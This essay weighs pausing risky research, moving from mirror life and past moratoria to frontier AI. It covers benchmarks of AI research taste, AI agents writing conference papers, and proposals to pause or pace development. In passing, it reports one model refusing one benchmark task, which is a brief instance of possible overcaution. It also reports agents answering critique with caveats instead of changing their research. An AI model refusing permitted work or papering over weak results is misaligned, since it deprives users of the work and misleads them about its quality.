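*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a naturally contained system that would not interact with other organisms. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned against creating it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that this lack of interaction was the danger. Immune systems, predators and viruses recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and might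 fail to recognise bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Such bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them.

Most of these scientists were sceptical at first, and some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Their change of mind deserves some weight, since they were arguing against their own ambitions. Still, the evidence was indirect. It came from experiments on mirror molecules, such as tests showing that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies, and from reasoning about how a whole mirror cell would behave. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

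Funders can probably stop work on mirror cells for now by refusing to pay for it, because building one would take large investments. Public bodies in Europe, the United States and China once supported research in this direction, some of it as late as 2019. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no active project. But *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, which would let more groups attempt it.

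A ban on mirror organisms themselves would sacrifice few benefits. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living cells, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Adamala and colleagues propose stopping short of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would also forbid an earlier step, building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. That would sacrifice more, because a mirror ribosome would also be useful for making drugs.

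The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers question calling for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. According to the blog post *Mirror Life*, Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror molecules, compares halting progress now to banning gene cloning before it had produced insulin. The comparison is a good argument against banning mirror molecules but a weak one against banning mirror bacteria, whose main proposed benefits are available by other means. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) want society to decide at successive points whether to develop the precursor technologies. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the 2024 warning.

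The warning's condition for lifting the ban is "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, but nobody has specified what would count. Experts at a British government meeting in 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed. If so, the condition may be impossible to meet safely, which would make the ban permanent. Researchers can, however, test part of the argument without building a cell, by exposing immune systems to mirror molecules. A strong immune response would weaken the case for the ban.

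Institutions have mostly agreed with the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many of their responses. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026, an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association called for national and international frameworks and affirmed that mirror organisms "should never be created" (quoted in GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) sees few foreseeable benefits, and the UN board wants governments to agree on red lines in a global forum.

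These statements are advice. The US policy of July 2026 has more force because it classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal funding. But the policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories or other countries' governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects voluntary commitments and an international code of conduct to prepare the way for stronger government action.

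### When pauses have held

| | Who could do the work | Commercial stakes | Checking compliance | Test for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | A few laboratories | Small in 1974, soon large | Informal, through colleagues and publications | A planned meeting |
| **Grey goo** | Nobody | None in the replicators, large in nanotechnology | Nothing to check | None |
| **Gain-of-function** | Perhaps dozens of institutions | Small | Through grants, with disputed definitions | A new policy |
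| **Mirror life** | Nobody yet | Small for cells, larger for molecules | Possible for purchases of key materials, hard for released cells | Evidence of safety, not specified |

The recombinant DNA pause held when few people could do the work and many of them wanted to wait. The gain-of-function pause held, at least for the projects it named, because one government funded them. It did not cover private research. The restraint on mirror life has not had a real test, since nobody can yet build a mirror cell. Concern about grey goo never led to a pause.

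Past pauses depended less on good verification than one might expect. Most scientists complied with the 1974 pause without inspections, when they had little to gain by cheating. Informal checks looked weaker once the stakes rose. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone an insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later. Existing health surveillance could not detect a released mirror organism. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a detector that uses polarised light to tell mirror molecules from ordinary ones, and suggest ways to test it without creating anything dangerous.

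The conditions for resuming work also affected how long the pauses lasted. A meeting or a new policy can end a pause even if the danger remains, while a demand for evidence can prolong it indefinitely if nobody is allowed to gather the evidence. None of the four pauses had an agreed level of risk at which work could restart.

A longer pause must yield more knowledge to be worthwhile. In the running example, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, Pace is worth 64.2. If a test catches a share c of catastrophes in advance, society avoids a loss of 300 in those cases, so testing first and choosing Pace after a clean result is worth 64.2 + 30c before the loss from delay. Delay removes 5 percent of that value a year, so a seven-month pause removes about 3 percent and is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 7 percent or so of catastrophes. A pause of 38 months, as long as the one on gain-of-function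 research, removes about 15 percent, so the test must catch about 38 percent. The decision is easier for mirror life, because giving up the organism sacrifices so little that even a permanent ban could be worthwhile.

Four hand-picked cases cannot show which condition matters most. The recombinant DNA pause was short, involved few practitioners and had low commercial stakes, so any of these might explain why people complied. People also remember famous pauses better than appeals that everyone ignored. The birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 showed that one scientist can break a widely shared restraint. None of the four cases required large companies to stop developing a product that was already earning them money.

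## Whether to slow frontier AI

Past pauses did not involve technologies that already earned companies a great deal of money, as frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at any given time) does. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of two frontier AI companies called for limits on the pace of development. Some critics wanted an immediate pause, and others thought any pause would be a mistake. These critics disagree partly about how close AI is to improving itself, which researchers have begun to measure.

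### Choosing experiments

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They call the ability to do these things well taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design and interpret experiments for a given problem.

The test has eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The system then decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The same agent writes the code for the experts and the system, so programming skill should make little difference.

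If a model takes 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took a human expert 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with about $9,100, including salary, for the expert.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If it kept doubling every three months for another year, it would reach about 37, and a model would need little more than an hour of computing to match the expert's 40 hours. At the earlier rate, it would reach only about 4.

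Models have become much quicker at reaching a given score, but their final scores after the full 40 hours have not accelerated in the same way. Those scores doubled about every 15 months over the whole period. If each improvement takes many more experiments than the last, as Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find would predict, much of the gain in efficiency will be needed just to keep progress steady.

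Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' solutions by novelty, and none had a major component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so this result does not show that people are more inventive. It may only mean that 40 hours on one chip is too little time to invent much. The strongest experts did have a clear advantage in that they began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check.

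These tasks are tidier than most research because a score immediately shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though this could be chance with so few tasks.

They also put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51 to 88 percent. In that scenario, better choice of experiments is enough by itself to make each round of progress faster than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that taste improves as quickly in a large laboratory's work as it does on small, easily scored tasks.

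### Writing research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a larger part of the job. They found two teams of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing credit. The human teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

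The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

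Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with different software and another company's model, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Both studies used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so they can be compared directly. The model wrote the rejected papers, but its multiplier in TasteVal was 0.84, not far below that of the best human experts. Apparently it can choose experiments well when someone else has set the problem and the scoring, but can still do poor research when it has to decide what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5's multiplier is almost three times as high, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

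### From faster research to self-improvement

The missing judgement matters because it limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose people spend 80 days of a 100-day research project designing and running experiments, and the other 20 choosing the question and judging whether they have answered it. If AI reduced the 80 days to nothing, research would go five times as fast. Further improvements in the AI's experiments would not speed it up further, because people would still need the other 20 days.

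A fivefold increase could leave a legislature with little time to respond. An intelligence explosion would probably require AI to take over the remaining 20 days as well. The rejected papers suggest that AI could not do this in mid-2026, but they don't show how long that will remain true.

Neither study tests the step Chalmers identified as crucial, which is whether more capable AI is proportionately better at designing its successor. Each task ends with a solution or a paper, and nobody uses the result to build a better AI system for research and repeat the process. The best evidence about that process would come from inside the AI laboratories, which also have models that outside researchers cannot test. A poor result from a public model is therefore only limited reassurance.

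### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective measures that become hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

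This resembles Collingridge's control dilemma, in which a technology becomes entrenched by the time people understand it. The difference with AI is that the evidence may also be out of date by the time a government has collected it. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, needed about seven times as much computing as the best expert on four of the TasteVal tasks, so a government looking for acceleration on this measure in late 2025 would have found none. Less than a year later, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert across the seven tasks it attempted, having refused the eighth.

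Governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. In terms of the running example, the proposals differ mainly over the chance of catastrophe, the harm that Pace prevents, what society loses by stopping, and what rivals do.

### Pausing now

In March 2023, the signers of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The signers wanted powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Reason magazine called this a demand for nearly perfect foresight, which overstates it, since people can be confident without being certain. But the letter did not specify how confident they had to be or how to judge whether they had reached that level.

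The AI Futures Project now proposes halting AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

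This plan depends on how long alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) will take. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the safety research organisation Resolution, is also worried about the current plans. He said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that nobody has a strong argument that they will work.

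In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, focuses on what a pause would sacrifice. She writes that the danger of too much regulation is tiny compared with the danger of too little. She compares people who worry about a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

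The original table does not support "minuscule", because stopping gives up a possible gain of 400 to avoid a possible loss of 1000. Grace's claim fits better if the catastrophe is much worse than in the table, as it is for people who count future generations, or if stopping only delays the benefit.

### The fear that a pause would be permanent

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably end the present period of rapid progress. On this view, AI advances because computers keep getting better and investors keep spending more. Investment depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors away, restarting would be difficult, and progress would depend on improvements in computers alone, which are slower. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, worse than a moderate risk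 of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would eventually die anyway.

The argument about investors is plausible, but it supports a long delay better than a permanent end. If computers kept improving, AI would become cheaper to develop each year, and investors could return. The comparison with extinction also gives little weight to future generations, who could still be born if superintelligence were never built, but not if humanity went extinct.

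In the running example, the disagreement with Grace determines whether stopping first is better than Pace. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and society stops for five years to develop a test that catches four in five catastrophes in advance. This plan is worth 106 before the loss from delay, and 82 after losing 5 percent a year. If there is a chance k that development never restarts, its value falls to 82 × (1 − k). Pace is worth 64.2, so stopping first is better only if k is below about 22 percent. Grace's view implies that k is well below this, and wolajacy's implies that it is well above.

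The economics writer Nicholas Decker opposes stopping for a different reason. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. In the table, his view corresponds to a chance of catastrophe close to zero for now, which favours Proceed. But this answers Lifland only if three years is enough time to prepare. If alignment takes longer, a catastrophe four years away may already be a reason to slow down. Decker's post carries advertising from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, though he says the sponsorship does not influence his views.

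### Pacing development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects both a pause and full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

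Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments affect that chance. The running example instead assumes that Pace reduces the loss from 1000 to 300 without changing the chance. The two assumptions give similar results, since preventing seven in ten catastrophes is worth slightly more than making each one 70 percent less damaging. Amodei's assumption fits extinction better, because a speed limit might prevent extinction but could not make it less severe.

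He proposes a law with five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
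- Models that reach certain levels of capability cannot go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, because it delays when each model can help build the next. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, because the delays accumulate. The group welcomes this but wants a longer wait.

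Lifland also supports letting governments block dangerous models, but expects disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk, because so little about the risks can be measured. His group sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a limit is easier to define, but it would also slow harmless research.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a related proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their proposal resembles an adaptive speed limit, so it needs a measure of capability that companies cannot manipulate. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a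 model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model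 by at least six weeks* that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in this industry. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Both judgements can be right, since Anthropic may lose several weeks of its lead over competitors while the rest of its research continues and progress towards dangerous capabilities therefore barely slows. The group expects the 14-day wait to matter more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and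 that of white-collar work by about four if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

A delay of two or three days can prevent very little harm by itself. In the running example, a speed limit that does not reduce the damage is worth −5.8 at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 0 for Stop and 26 for Proceed. The delay is therefore valuable mainly for the safety work it allows or for its influence on other companies. Restraint without progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risks only postpones the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, treats all three as necessary for safe development.

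Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of the announcement wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut eleven days earlier, so it has strong reasons both to avoid falling behind and to be seen as careful. Evaluators working inside the company could help settle these doubts if they were free to publish their findings.

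### Doubts that speed is the main problem

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who want resilience to become central, do not fit neatly into any of these groups. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that capabilities alone determine what happens to society. They doubt that slowing a few leading companies would prevent most of the harm.

Their view also affects how much harm slowing down would do. They accept that clinical trials may hold back new treatments more than drug discovery does, and they want to find ways to speed trials up. If trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI would postpone cures by less than a year, and Pace would lose less than the 100 in the table. If governments removed the bottleneck, the same delay would lead to more deaths.

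They would probably revise their position if AI agents began to do good open-ended research. They report that, so far, the gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. If that gap closed, human organisations could still slow the use of AI in the wider economy but would have much less influence on the speed of research inside a laboratory.

### Stopping alone

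A company or country that holds back also has to consider what its rivals will do. The writer Scott Alexander coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") in an essay arguing against that strategy. He describes its supporters as wanting companies and countries to stop, and worried employees to resign, whether or not anyone else does the same.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument in order to criticise it. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people also need a Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety stay in the race and use any lead they have to make their systems safer. He argues that Plan C would be less likely to succeed if those companies stopped or their most worried employees left.

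A comment by Roger Dearnaley under StanislavKrym's post considers whether a careful company should stop developing AI when its rivals might continue. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the careful company develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping lowers the chance from 80 to 60 percent unless it persuades everyone else to stop too, which would raise the chance to 95 percent. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least about a 57 percent chance of persuading the others.

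Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks that Alexander chose the weakest version of the proposal, and defends a limited, conditional pause. The company would stop training frontier models, and perhaps also stop smaller research aimed at new capabilities. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume training if nobody followed. If the attempt failed, the company would lose only part of its lead. If that loss lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 78 percent, the pause would need about a 12 percent chance of persuading the others to be worthwhile, instead of 57 percent.

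The figure of 80 percent also assumes that the careful company would otherwise reach the most dangerous systems first and have time to make them safe. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead in which to work on alignment. If the company had only a 50 percent chance of being first, staying in the race would give a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, and even an unconditional stop would need only a 29 percent chance of persuading the others to match that.

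In a later reply, Alexander says he would welcome a pause agreed among the most careful companies. But the obvious form of agreement, in which each company promises to stop if the others do, would be hard to carry out. Irving points out that every company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. A company that has already paused gives its rivals clearer evidence of its intentions.

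Extending the running example to two equal developers shows the problem. Assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Each developer receives the benefits of its own choice, but if either goes at full speed, both suffer the full loss of 1000 in a catastrophe. The table gives the first developer's expected value.

| | Rival proceeds | Rival paces |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Proceed** | 26 | 26 |
| **Pace** | −5.8 | 64.2 |

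A developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 45 percent likely to slow down too, and race otherwise. The main obstacle to slowing down is a lack of trust, which one developer could help overcome by taking a visible first step.

The obstacle is greater if a developer can win customers or power by racing while its rival holds back. Once that advantage is worth more than 38, racing is better whatever the rival does, and setting a good example is no longer enough. Amodei hopes that competition for talented staff will instead encourage companies to act responsibly. He reports that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. But he admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s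 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that spreading these practices doesn't justify speeding up the field, because he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

Some critics reject the comparison of odds altogether. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalist race, since both call for the people who consider themselves the good side to build dangerous AI first. Alexander replied that he would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead offers the analogy of a company that begins building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

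The two analogies differ over what a careful developer adds to the world. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and they may deter an attack. If a superintelligent system cannot be controlled, it is dangerous whoever builds it, and a second developer only makes it arrive sooner. But who builds it matters a great deal if careful work can make such a system safe. Most of the argument about stopping alone therefore depends on how much safer a careful company would be, which neither TasteVal nor the rejected papers measure.
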